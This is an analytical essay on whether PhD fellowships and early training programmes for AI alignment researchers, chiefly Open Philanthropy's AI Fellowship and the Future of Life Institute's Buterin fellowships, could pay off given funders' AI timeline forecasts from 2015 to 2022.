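# PhD Fellowships and Early Training Programmes for AI Alignment Researchers: Was There Time for Them to Pay Off?

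## What is a research talent pipeline, and how long does it take?

A research talent pipeline is the series of steps by which newcomers become researchers in a field: first contact with the field, short training, a degree, a first job and, for some, leading research. From about 2015 to 2022, a few funders and career advisers tried to build one for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, reliably try to do what their designers intend. They supported PhD students and early training programmes, and could expect most of the results five to ten years later. Some of them thought very powerful AI might arrive not long after that, which is why people still argue about whether the pipeline was too long.

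One of those funders was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Daniel Dewey (2017), then its programme officer for the subject, explained its thinking in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* and singled out two lines of alignment research, reward learning and reliability. Developers can easily give a system a goal that is measured by a number, such as the balance of a bank account, but most of what people care about has no such measure. Researchers in reward learning therefore look for ways to let a system learn what people want by interacting with them, and to make it act cautiously where its estimate of what they want is poor. Reliability research addresses the problem that developers train a system on a limited set of situations, and it may behave differently in others.

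Open Philanthropy planned around a broader idea, transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Any kind of system with an effect that large would qualify, including automated science if it sped up technology enough, and perhaps systems that run companies without people. A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when transformative or human-level AI will arrive. Dewey put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, which gives one point on his timelines and little information about the rest.

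Field-building is spending meant to increase the number and quality of people working on a problem, rather than to buy a particular result. Dewey thought transformative AI was much more likely to go well if a profession had already existed for some time, with members criticising each other's work, than if it came as a surprise and hardly anyone had made a career of thinking about it. He also argued, more practically, that nobody can rerun history to learn which intervention helped, but a funder can at least count the people in a field. That is a fair point about measurement, but a head count shows only that a field has grown, and Dewey himself allowed that growth might be the wrong goal.

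### The field between 2015 and 2017

Few researchers worked on AI safety in the mid-2010s. In 2014 nearly all the work was done at two institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which together spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Spending across the field rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. By then more than 50 organisations had some programme in the area, but most were tiny. MIRI, the largest technical group, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. Google DeepMind was probably next, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had just joined. OpenAI and Google Brain each had perhaps one or less.

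The spending figures somewhat overstate the field's growth. AI Impacts assumed that each researcher in a company cost $300,000 a year, so the recorded spending on someone who left a thinly funded non-profit for OpenAI could rise about tenfold while they did the same work. Several key researchers had made such moves.

Head counts are even rougher, and they usually cover "AI safety", a wider label than alignment. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a tally from 2022, cites an estimate of about 30 researchers in 2017 from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) originally gave about 50 for 2015, but its author agreed this was too high after a reader who had been around at the time said he would have guessed 30 at most. It estimates that the technical field had about 600 full-time equivalents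 in 2025. The author estimated each organisation's staff from team pages and published work, and calls the final numbers intuitive guesses, but the field of 2015 would still be small after any plausible correction.

A student who wanted to work on alignment had few places to train. MIRI offered jobs but not degrees, and its research agenda put little weight on deep learning, which most of the rest of AI was adopting. Universities had the right skills but very few professors who worked on alignment. By mid-2017 Open Philanthropy had made large grants to two groups of senior academics, one around Stuart Russell at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and one around Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. It was also paying for exploratory conversations with other individual professors. Dewey described this as a chicken-and-egg problem. A research field needs professors who can host students, students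 who want to work on the problem, and workshops where the two can meet, and it is hard to get any of these going without the others.

Funders were also scarce. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, to pass on to researchers. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the institute's 2015 grants round, which funded 37 projects. Two years later, Dewey had seen few other funders follow.

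The grants in that round were poorly suited to doctoral training. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), the staff noted that many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than they would have expected a single graduate student to cost. The institute also had to issue its multi-year grants one year at a time, which made it harder for grantees to plan hires. A professor would have struggled to promise a student funding for a full PhD on these terms. Up to 2017, Open Philanthropy had supported students mainly through their professors' grants. That autumn it hoped to start funding some of them directly, through what became the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship.

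### How long each step takes

The best figures are for the PhD itself. The United States government surveys people who complete research doctorates at American universities, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* gives medians for those who finished in 2024. In computer science, the median time to finish was 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, 6.8 years from the start of any graduate study, and 8.0 years from the bachelor's degree. The second figure is higher than the first partly because 70% of these graduates had also earned a master's degree, not always at the same university. The median age at graduation was 30.4.

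The median time from programme start to doctorate in computer and information sciences has barely changed. It was 5.7 years for 2014, 5.8 for 2019 and 5.6 for 2024, according to the agency's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. Anyone planning a PhD programme in 2017 therefore had good reason to expect it to take nearly six years, and that would have been about right. The medians leave out people who dropped out, so they don't measure how likely a student is to finish.

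Doctorates are shorter in Britain. Under the *EPSRC Doctoral Training Partnerships* guidance from UKRI, the country's public research funder, universities can support a student for three to four years, and the average award is three and a half. Some students submit their theses after the funding ends. *Doctoral education in Europe today* (Marti and Peneoasu, 2025) reports a European University Association survey of 217 universities, covering all subjects. The average full-time doctorate took three to four years at 40% of them, four and a half at 28%, and five or more at 26%. In the association's previous survey, the share at three to four years was 51%. Times Higher Education reported that, in an earlier survey by the association, 34% of doctoral candidates had not finished within six years, and many of those had probably dropped out.

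Counted from the bachelor's degree, the European route to a PhD saves less than the two years that the length of the doctorate alone suggests. European students normally take a master's degree first, while many American programmes admit people straight from a bachelor's degree and teach the master's material in the first years.

Official figures are much less helpful for the years after the PhD. Most new graduates spend some years as research contributors, working on questions someone else has chosen. A minority become research leads, who choose the questions and direct other people. Three to five years is a reasonable working assumption for the move from contributor to lead, but the time varies a great deal between people, and a fast-growing company may give someone a team much sooner than a university would.

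### A student who starts in autumn 2018

A student who began an American computer science PhD in autumn 2018 would finish in 2023 if she were quick and took five years. At the median pace of 5.7 years, she would finish around the middle of 2024, at about 30. Counting back eight years from 2024 puts her bachelor's degree in 2016, so she would have been an undergraduate when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and brought the subject many new readers.

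| Step | Usual length | Her calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree, perhaps first contact with alignment | 4 years | 2012 to 2016 |
| A job, a master's degree or short training | about 2 years | 2016 to 2018 |
| PhD | 5.7 years (official median) | 2018 to 2023 or 2024 |
| Research contributor | 3 to 5 years (assumed) | until some time between 2026 and 2029 |
| Research lead, until her own first PhD student graduates | 5.7 years or more | until some time between 2032 and 2035 |

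A student who began in Britain in the same month, with three and a half years of funding, would be funded until spring 2022. In October 2026, the American student is two or three years past her degree and, on the assumption above, only now close to leading her own research group.

PhD students do research while they train, and in machine learning they publish at conferences without waiting for the thesis. Their time to productivity, the years between entering training and producing research that others in the field use, can therefore be much shorter than the degree. If our student writes a paper in her third year that other people build on, her time to productivity is three years, and she reaches it in 2021. Dewey was counting on this, and expected many of the good ideas to come from the PhD students, because they would have started on the problem early and been free to try different approaches.

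### Why supervisors take longest to produce

None of this helps with the last row of the table, because a person who can supervise others has usually been through every earlier step in sequence. More money can put more students into a PhD programme in the same year, but it does very little to make them finish sooner. The number of supervisors also limits the number of students. If ten professors are willing to supervise alignment research and each takes one new student a year, the field gets at most ten new PhDs a year, starting nearly six years later, however many good applicants there are. The field can raise that limit from within only once some of those students become supervisors.

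Growth makes the shortage worse. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical researchers has grown by 21% a year since 2010. At that rate, the field becomes almost seven times as large in ten years, which is about how long our student takes to go from starting a PhD to leading a group. By then, most senior researchers are people who entered when the field was much smaller, so there are few of them relative to its new size. If the early head counts are too high, as the author concedes for 2015, the real growth was faster and the imbalance greater.

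Funders saw the problem at the time. In early 2017, AI Impacts urged the field to develop more principal investigators, who head research groups and hold their grants. The obvious shortcut was to persuade professors who already had groups to take up alignment, which would avoid the training stages in the table. Dewey reported that finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than he expected.

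But this shortcut adds nothing to the supply of supervision if a professor only relabels existing work. After watching the 2015 grants for a year and a half, Open Philanthropy had grown more worried about proposals that mentioned AI safety and then continued work the researchers would have done anyway. A funder who is not an expert may struggle to tell whether the research has changed. Open Philanthropy responded by having long personal conversations with professors and students before making grants. This is sensible but slow, and it uses up the time of the few people able to have those conversations.

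Training new people from the start avoids the labelling problem but takes most of a decade to produce a research lead. Whether it was a good use of money between 2015 and 2022 depends on how many of the people it supported reached productive work in time, given when transformative AI might arrive, and on whether the long training was worth the delay compared with going straight to work. Even if many of them were productive in time, the delay may not have been worth it, since someone who did useful research by 2024 might have done it by 2020 without the PhD.

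## Did the funders really assume that decades were available?

People who think the pipeline was too long often blame its funders' forecasts. They say Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for slow training because its staff thought advanced AI was decades away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a broad version of this charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He believed that people with median forecasts of 30 years or more had controlled Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk, and he invited insiders to prove him wrong. (Someone's median forecast is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.)

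He was thinking more of grants to MIRI than of PhD students, but PhD funding takes longer to produce results than most grants, so the charge, if true, would matter a great deal for it. In 2016 and 2017, before they had a record to defend, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote down what they were planning for.

### Karnofsky's 10%

Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, published two posts on the subject in 2016. In the first, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition of transformative AI to the loose comparison with the industrial revolution. AI systems would qualify if they could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then caused a change on that scale. They would also qualify if they could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of all wages, for about what it costs to employ people. A third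 way to qualify was to cause the change directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons. AI could meet this definition without matching people at everything, and Karnofsky's forecast relied on there being many routes to the same result.

He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support a chance of at least 1%.

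Surveys of experts had only a small part in this. An earlier overview from the same funder, now Coefficient Giving, had cited surveys in which many AI researchers saw a substantial chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years. Karnofsky thought Müller and Bostrom's 2014 survey was the most useful. When leading researchers in that survey estimated the year by which there would be a 10% chance of such machines, their median answer was 2024 and their mean answer was 2034. But he suspected that most of them had answered without much thought.

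He relied more on long conversations with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young researchers he had befriended through his charity work and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. With three others, they were listing the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI systems could not. It was not clear that the list was long, or that anything on it needed decades of trial and error. Together, their views suggested a chance of 10% or more.

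This evidence is thin, and Karnofsky admitted that readers could not check most of it. Still, he meant the 10% seriously. He gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat over the same 20 years, so he was not giving 10% to everything he couldn't rule out.

The 10% is a minimum and doesn't imply a median. In his second post, Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away", and Yudkowsky could fairly conclude that Karnofsky thought it was probably a long way off. But Karnofsky gave the problem more priority because he saw a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, regardless of which date was most likely. He wrote that without that chance, he would still have worked on the problem, but would have given it less priority.

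He also explained that he chose 20 years because philanthropy often takes a very long time to produce results, especially when it supports the gradual growth of a field. He thought a donor should therefore treat a 20-year window as "urgent". The chance that transformative AI might arrive within that window also removed one of his old doubts and made him more willing to fund technical research straight away. He had thought such early work would probably be useless, because developers would eventually build transformative AI with quite different methods, but a 20-year timeline left less time for the methods to change.

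Karnofsky's main reason for building a field was that, even if that research came to nothing, more people with strong technical backgrounds would be thinking about the risks, and they could be useful later in ways nobody could predict. He thought machine learning researchers had little incentive to take up the subject on their own. His list of things to fund included "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and similar programmes for people who would understand both machine learning and its risks.

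Karnofsky called 20 years urgent but then chose an activity he described as "necessarily slow". These positions are consistent only if a field can mature in less than 20 years, and he did not estimate how long that would take. Open Philanthropy was still looking for past cases in which donors had helped technical fields grow.

### Dewey's case for PhD students

A year later, Dewey turned these reasons into a plan. He began by replacing the "20 years" that Open Philanthropy had used in 2016 with a fixed date, 2036. He did not want to keep saying "20 years" as time passed, because that would have let the staff feel that they always had 20 years left.

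He then contrasted a world surprised by transformative AI with one where a profession already exists. The plan was to make the second more likely by growing both the policy and technical fields.

Dewey then said that Open Philanthropy's staff increasingly believed they could make the most difference if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can, arrived soon. A major criterion for its grants was therefore whether the work would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years.

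He said that an alignment community built up over many decades could obviously be useful. But he thought that funding PhD students was also "among the best ways" to have experts ready if timelines were short, because the students already had many of the necessary skills and a funder could get them working on the problem as soon as possible.

Before the fellowship existed, the officer in charge of the programme said publicly that he was choosing grants for the case where AI came early, and that PhD funding met that criterion. This is the best evidence against the common claim that the funders assumed decades were available.

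The test was not very strict, though, because "early" meant within 20 years. An American student who began a PhD in autumn 2018 would typically finish in 2024 and see her own first PhD student graduate between 2032 and 2035. One full generation of training would therefore barely fit before 2036. If AI came in 2026 instead, the field would have her research but none from anyone she had trained. The two-worlds argument has the same weakness, since a profession has the least time to form if AI arrives early.

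Karnofsky and Dewey had some reason, on their own numbers, not to worry much that AI would arrive while the student was still in training. If we spread a 10% chance evenly over the 20 years from 2016, which neither of them claimed to do, about four percentage points fall before she finishes in 2024. They had said *at least* 10%, so the real figure could have been higher, but the risk would have looked small compared with everything that might happen later.

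Dewey chose PhD students because they "already" had the skills. That is a good reason to recruit a fourth-year student who might change topic and produce something useful within a year or two, but a much weaker reason to tell an undergraduate to spend the next six years getting a doctorate. Both could apply to the fellowship. Dewey also did not compare PhD funding with other quick ways to get experts, such as paying experienced engineers to retrain.

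He did consider that the whole effort might be unnecessary. Some AI researchers had told him that alignment would mostly get solved in the course of making AI useful, while others thought the work should already have started. If the problem turned out to be easier than expected, he said, having built the field anyway would still be a pretty good worst case. But it would be worse if the problem were hard and AI arrived while most of the new researchers were still students.

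### Where the funders did write as if there was time

Other documents have a more relaxed tone. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote on the *AI Fellowship* web page that AI would eventually be much more capable than any human or group of humans, and that there was "a reasonable chance that this will happen in the next few decades". The phrase was still on the page when they paused the programme.

This wording is limited evidence of what the funders assumed. AI that outperforms any group of people is a higher bar than transformative AI, so a later date for it would not contradict what Dewey had said. A reasonable chance within a few decades is also compatible with a real chance within one. But the wording gave applicants no reason to hurry, and a student deciding between a job and a PhD would not have learned from it that Open Philanthropy was choosing its grants with short timelines in mind.

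The Future of Life Institute, which had run the 2015 grants round, came closer to fitting the common claim that funders assumed decades were available. Its staff wrote in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the necessary safety research "may take decades to complete", so it was prudent to start at once. They also reported that most AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico had guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, and that the median answer in a poll there was 2045.

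If the research takes decades and AI is 30 years away, there isn't much slack, which is an argument for starting immediately. But that argument relies on AI being fairly far off. If the research needs 30 years and AI arrives in ten, starting now is still sensible but won't be enough, and a funder would have to ask which part could be done in ten.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute used almost the same sentence on the page for its *Fellowships*, which have supported PhD students and postdoctoral researchers since 2021. The sentence is still there in 2026, beside a notice that the institute will take no applications this autumn while it reconsiders the programme. It was probably just standard text by then, but it made less and less sense as forecast AI timelines got shorter.

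In one text, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the plan does depend on having decades. The writer called it lucky that human-level AI was "decades away at least" according to most experts and surveys, and possibly centuries, and added that "we need that time". The writer still concluded that people should begin immediately, because the problems would get harder the longer they waited.

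### What the insiders remember

Several people who had been around at the time replied to Yudkowsky's challenge. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, recalled in the same discussion that many people in 2017, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, had timelines of 10 to 20 years.

In 2017 Toby Ord, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked well-known colleagues there to draw curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each date. Their eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle one was 2034. They were not funders, but they worked at one of the two institutes that had done nearly all the field's research a few years earlier.

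A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with timelines shorter than 30 years and a risk of disaster above 10%. The commenter said many staff had thought they could do the most good in those scenarios.

People gave these accounts from memory years later, and some of those people have a reputation to protect. But the accounts agree with what Dewey said in 2017, which makes them more credible.

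Yudkowsky anticipated that people would point to the 10% figure. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink within the next week. The passenger may be taking the danger more seriously than the others on board, but the announcement calms everyone down. This is a fair complaint about how Karnofsky's posts may have sounded to outsiders. It doesn't show that Open Philanthropy ignored the possibility that AI would arrive early when it chose its grants, which was what Yudkowsky had asked about.

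The argument over medians also matters less for whether students could finish their PhDs than for whether they could go on to supervise others. A student who started in 2018 would finish in 2024, well before either 2034 or 2050. But on Ord's median, there was about an even chance that AGI would arrive by the time she had trained a student of her own.

### Three assumptions behind long training

The claim that funders "assumed decades" combines three beliefs that a person can hold independently: that AI is far off, that training is worthwhile whether AI is near or far, and that little is lost if someone starts full-time work five years later.

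| Source | Is AI far off? | Does training pay whether AI is near or far? | Does a five-year delay cost little? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, both posts | Quite possibly, but 20 years was the case to prepare for | Yes, in general terms: he preferred work that would help in many scenarios | No argument either way |
| Dewey | Uncertain: a chance of more than 10% by 2036, and short timelines were the case to prepare for | Yes, for people who already have the skills | No argument, but he wanted students to start as soon as possible |
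| Open Philanthropy, fellowship page | Perhaps a few decades | Partly: support for young researchers is one of the best options, with no mention of timing | No argument either way |
| Future of Life Institute, *Benefits & Risks* | Yes, on most guesses | Only if the research finishes in time | No: research should start now |
| Future of Life Institute, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* | Yes | No: the work needs the time | No: waiting makes the problems harder |

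The last column shows that nobody argued that a five-year delay does little harm, although the case for a long pipeline depends on that claim more than on any other. Even if training is worthwhile on every timeline, going straight to work might be better. The Future of Life Institute's warnings about waiting concern the field as a whole, which can start at once while its individual members spend years in training.

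Dewey may have left the point out because he did not think of a PhD as a delay. He expected students to do some of the best research during the degree, in which case the only loss is whatever they could have done faster elsewhere. His expectation is plausible for a student whose supervisor lets her work on alignment from the first year, but much less so for one who spends three years on courses and her supervisor's other projects. None of these writers gave the numbers needed to estimate how much would be lost.

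### How the forecasts moved, and when to judge the results

Some prominent forecasts moved considerably earlier between 2020 and the end of 2022. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, using the human brain as one guide to how much they would need. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her best guess as an 18% chance by 2036 and 50% by 2050, though her most conservative and most aggressive assumptions gave anything from 2% to 45% by 2036. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reports that she had moved her median to 2040 by August 2022. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) also raised her chance for 2036 from about 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she now thought AI that could automate most AI research might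 be enough, because it could then speed up the rest. She also gave some weight to new evidence that larger models had kept improving and that progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations. She now saw a 15% chance by 2030, only about two years after a student who began an American PhD in autumn 2022 could expect to finish.

The end of 2022 is therefore a natural first date for judging what the programmes achieved. Open Philanthropy had chosen its last class of fellows, ChatGPT had just come out, and anyone who had feared that transformative AI would arrive early would have wanted to know what the students had already produced. The second date is the end of 2026, about halfway from Karnofsky's posts to 2036. By then, a student who began in 2020 and takes the median time will have finished, but most of those who began in 2021 or later will not. Long training looks worse at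 the earlier date, because many of the students were still in the middle of their degrees, and better at the later one, which counts work that would have come too late if transformative AI had arrived in 2023.

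## How did the PhD fellowships work, and whom did they fund?

Open Philanthropy named the first seven holders of its AI Fellowship in May 2018 and chose a new class every spring until 2022. Full-time PhD students in AI or machine learning could apply from any country and at any stage of the degree. Undergraduates about to start a PhD and students who already had other funding could also apply.

By the last round, each fellow received $40,000 a year to live on and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs. Open Philanthropy also paid their tuition and fees. Support ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, and Open Philanthropy could renew it after that. Fifth-year students could also apply, for one year at a time. A new student could count on five years of funding, which the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants had not offered.

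Fellows had unusual control over their funding. They could change topic within AI, take the funding to another supervisor or university, or defer it while they did an internship. Cassidy Laidlaw, a 2022 fellow at Berkeley, deferred his until 2023. Open Philanthropy claimed no rights over the research and did not restrict where fellows could intern. Staff said they would do their best to keep supporting fellows who wanted to work independently or outside a university. A fellow who became convinced that AI would arrive very soon could therefore at least ask to leave the degree and keep some of the funding.

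A student who brings her own salary can also choose her work more freely, so she is less likely to spend years on her supervisor's other projects. But she still needs a supervisor who knows something about alignment, and the fellowship did not pay for supervisors.

Staff also wanted the fellows to form a community. They planned to bring each class from 2018 to 2021 together with other researchers once or twice a year.

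### How Open Philanthropy chose fellows

Applicants sent a CV, up to three letters of recommendation and a two-page research statement. In the last round, two programme staff, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, read the statements. They knew the broad outlines of machine learning but did not consider themselves experts in any part of it, so some outside machine learning researchers read the statements too.

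The statement had to describe the topics the student cared about, why they cared, and how the work related to global catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Staff thought that a student's motivation and reasoning could be more informative than their immediate plans. An applicant could therefore succeed either by proposing research that staff considered directly valuable or by showing that they had thought carefully about how their research related to the risks. Fellows could change their plans afterwards.

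Staff gave applicants a list of example topics centred on alignment. Most fell under reward learning, reliability or interpretability (making it possible to inspect how a trained model works inside). They said they also expected fellows to come up with good directions of their own.

### Five classes and $8.7 million

The figures below come from Open Philanthropy's announcements of each class, all titled *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022). The percentages and averages are calculated from those figures.

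| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Share chosen | Total over five years | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | about 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | about 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | about 2.6% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 (5 profiles) | 397 | 1.0% (1.3% if 5) | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not stated | unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |
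| All | 40 | more than 1,132 up to 2021 | about 2.6% up to 2021 | $8,710,000 | $218,000 |

The programme was small and very selective. Over many years, it cost about a third more in total than AI Impacts estimated the whole field had spent in 2016. Staff expected to fund three to eight people a year, and in two years they funded more than eight.

More than 180 people applied in 2018, when the whole field of AI safety had perhaps a few dozen researchers. Most applicants must have been machine learning students from outside the field, so the low acceptance rate doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy turned away hundreds of would-be alignment researchers. Some of those rejected may have wanted to work on alignment, but Open Philanthropy published nothing about them.

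The average cost per fellow varied with tuition, cost-sharing and length of support. Three of the seven fellows in 2018 were at European universities, where tuition is often lower, compared with one of the eight in 2019. In 2022 another funder paid half the cost of five fellows. Students already partway through a PhD also needed fewer years of support. At $50,000 a year before tuition, the overall average of $218,000 would pay for a little over four years at a university that charged no tuition, and about three years at one that charged $25,000 a year.

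The published figures for the 2021 class are inconsistent. Open Philanthropy's text reported four fellows and $1,000,000, but then profiled five people: Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan and Tan Zhi-Xuan. Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, reported five fellows and $1,300,000. Neither organisation explained the discrepancy. The $300,000 difference is about what one full fellowship could cost at an expensive university, so the two accounts probably differ over one person. One student may never have taken up the money, or may have received it another way.

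The discrepancy for the 2018 class is smaller and easier to explain. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) gives $1,135,000, which is $110,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. The University of Oxford's news item at the time, *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*, also put the total at about $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy therefore probably started with the lower figure and raised it later. It had warned that the sums were estimates, because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain. With Good Ventures' figures for both years, the programme cost $8.9 million for 41 fellows, and the average hardly changes.

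### How many fellows were working on alignment?

Few of the early fellows described themselves as alignment researchers. In the 2018 class, Noam Brown used game theory to build systems that reason strategically, including the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. Jon Gauthier built computer models of how people acquire language. Felix Berkenkamp's and Aditi Raghunathan's work was closer to the funder's list of topics. Berkenkamp wanted robots to learn without doing anything unsafe, and Raghunathan worked on systems that stay reliable when someone tries to fool them.

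Fong worked on interpretability, which was also on the list, but she had her own reasons. She told her university that understanding neural networks would help people catch failures such as AI systems reflecting human biases. She also hoped to reduce the risks by encouraging more diversity among the people who develop AI. These concerns are reasonable but fairly different from the problem of controlling systems more capable than people.

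The next two classes were just as broad. Aidan Gomez, a 2019 fellow, was looking for ways to scale single neural networks towards trillions of parameters, which if anything would bring powerful AI closer. He was also interested in the risks of how people apply machine learning. In the 2020 class, Cody Coleman was trying to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce, and Stanislav Fort combined the science of deep learning with applications in physics.

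A rough measure of the change is how many profiles use some form of the word "align" about AI. In the 2018 to 2021 classes, 3 of 30 did (10%): Smitha Milli's in 2019, Dan Hendrycks's in 2020 and Burns's in 2021. In the 2022 class, 7 of 11 did (64%).

The count misses some relevant work. Ethan Perez, a 2020 fellow, wanted to train systems to answer questions that people cannot, which is close to the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Tan was studying how to infer people's goals from their actions. Johannes Treutlein, in the 2022 class, studied whether a model's objectives would hold up in new situations, but never used the word. The count can also include too much, since Qian Huang used the word in 2022 to describe making machine reasoning resemble human reasoning. Adjusting for such cases still would not make the earlier classes look like the last one.

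Part of the change came from the second funder in 2022, which required its fellows to work on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction and comparable disasters. Four of the five fellows it shared with Open Philanthropy used the word, but so did three of the other six, which is far more than in earlier years.

The people running the programme had also changed. Dewey investigated the grants for the first four classes, joined in 2020 by his colleague Catherine Olsson, while Beckstead and Bergal read the statements in the last round. By then, alignment students also had more professors to work with. Jacob Steinhardt, whom Karnofsky had consulted for his 2016 forecast, was advising fellows at Berkeley by 2020, including Hendrycks. In 2022 two fellows were working under David Krueger at Cambridge, and Laidlaw's advisers included Stuart Russell. Students may also simply have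 learnt the vocabulary by then, and the profiles give no way to tell these explanations apart.

When someone in an online discussion described the fellows as early-career AI safety researchers, Catherine Olsson of Open Philanthropy replied that most of them were not. The other person answered that the justification for funding them must then be quite different.

Someone who already plans to work on alignment may do so without a funder's help, while a strong student in another part of machine learning might never take it up. If she switches because of a fellowship, the field gains a researcher. This is a good argument for the broad early classes, but it depends on the fellows changing direction. Open Philanthropy had worried about researchers relabelling existing work for the 2015 grants, yet its own fellows were free to carry on as before. It was relying on careful selection and the influence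 of the community.

Outside the fellowship, Open Philanthropy funded two AI researchers for a narrower purpose. In 2018 it gave them scholarships worth about $159,000 over two years, which it described as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety.

### How far into their degrees were they?

Dewey's argument that PhD students are a quick source of experts applies best to those late in the degree, but the programme often picked people near the beginning. Only 14 of the 41 profiles give the student's year. Of those 14 students, six had not started their PhDs, three were in their first year, four were in their second, and one, Adam Gleave in the 2022 class, was a fifth-year student at Berkeley.

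The sample probably over-represents new students, who have more reason to mention that they have just started. Brown already had a famous result when he became a fellow, and Chris Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind during his doctorate. Still, at least 13 fellows had most of a PhD ahead of them. Three had yet to start in 2022, and a PhD of the usual American length would end around 2028, although one of them was going to Zurich, where PhDs may be shorter.

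More than half of the 41 fellows were at two Californian universities about an hour apart, with twelve at Berkeley and eleven at Stanford. This made it easier for them to meet each other, and they had excellent supervisors. But it also suggests that Open Philanthropy was choosing people who would have had good prospects without its help. That makes it hard to judge from the fellows' success how much difference the programme made compared with what they would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy also accepted students who already had funding, which makes this harder still.

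### An unexplained pause

Open Philanthropy did not choose another class after April 2022. According to an undated notice on the fellowship's web page, the programme would take no new applications "this year" and was "on pause until further notice". The notice gives no reason for the pause, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the date or the reason elsewhere.

The funder may have paused the programme because it thought PhDs had become too slow once forecasts got shorter, but a shortage of staff or a preference for funding students in other ways would have led to the same notice. The successor programme still pays for some PhDs.

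### The Vitalik Buterin fellowship

The Future of Life Institute started its own PhD fellowship in autumn 2021, with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) described the first terms in September. They were close to Open Philanthropy's, at $40,000 a year plus $10,000 for research, but the institute wanted only students who would start a PhD in 2022. It offered to pay shortlisted applicants' fees for up to five university applications and to direct them to suitable research groups. Open Philanthropy had not helped people get into PhD programmes.

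The institute had relaxed the eligibility rule by early October, according to *Announcing the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety* (2021), a post by someone who helped to run the fellowships. Existing PhD students could now apply if they had no other funding for this kind of research. Stipends would vary with local conditions outside the United States, Britain and Canada. Applications were due on 29 October, the same deadline Bergal had set in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), her call for what became Open Philanthropy's last class. Some students won both fellowships.

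The first Buterin class had eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral researcher. Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, reported that a panel of 25 academics had chosen them from almost 100 applications, so about 9% succeeded. Five of the eight PhD students (Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Treutlein, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin) were also Open Philanthropy fellows, and the two funders split the cost of these five fellowships equally. Open Philanthropy's announcement called the five "Postdoctoral" fellows, apparently by mistake, since they were all PhD students. Together, the two programmes chose 14 different PhD students in 2022.

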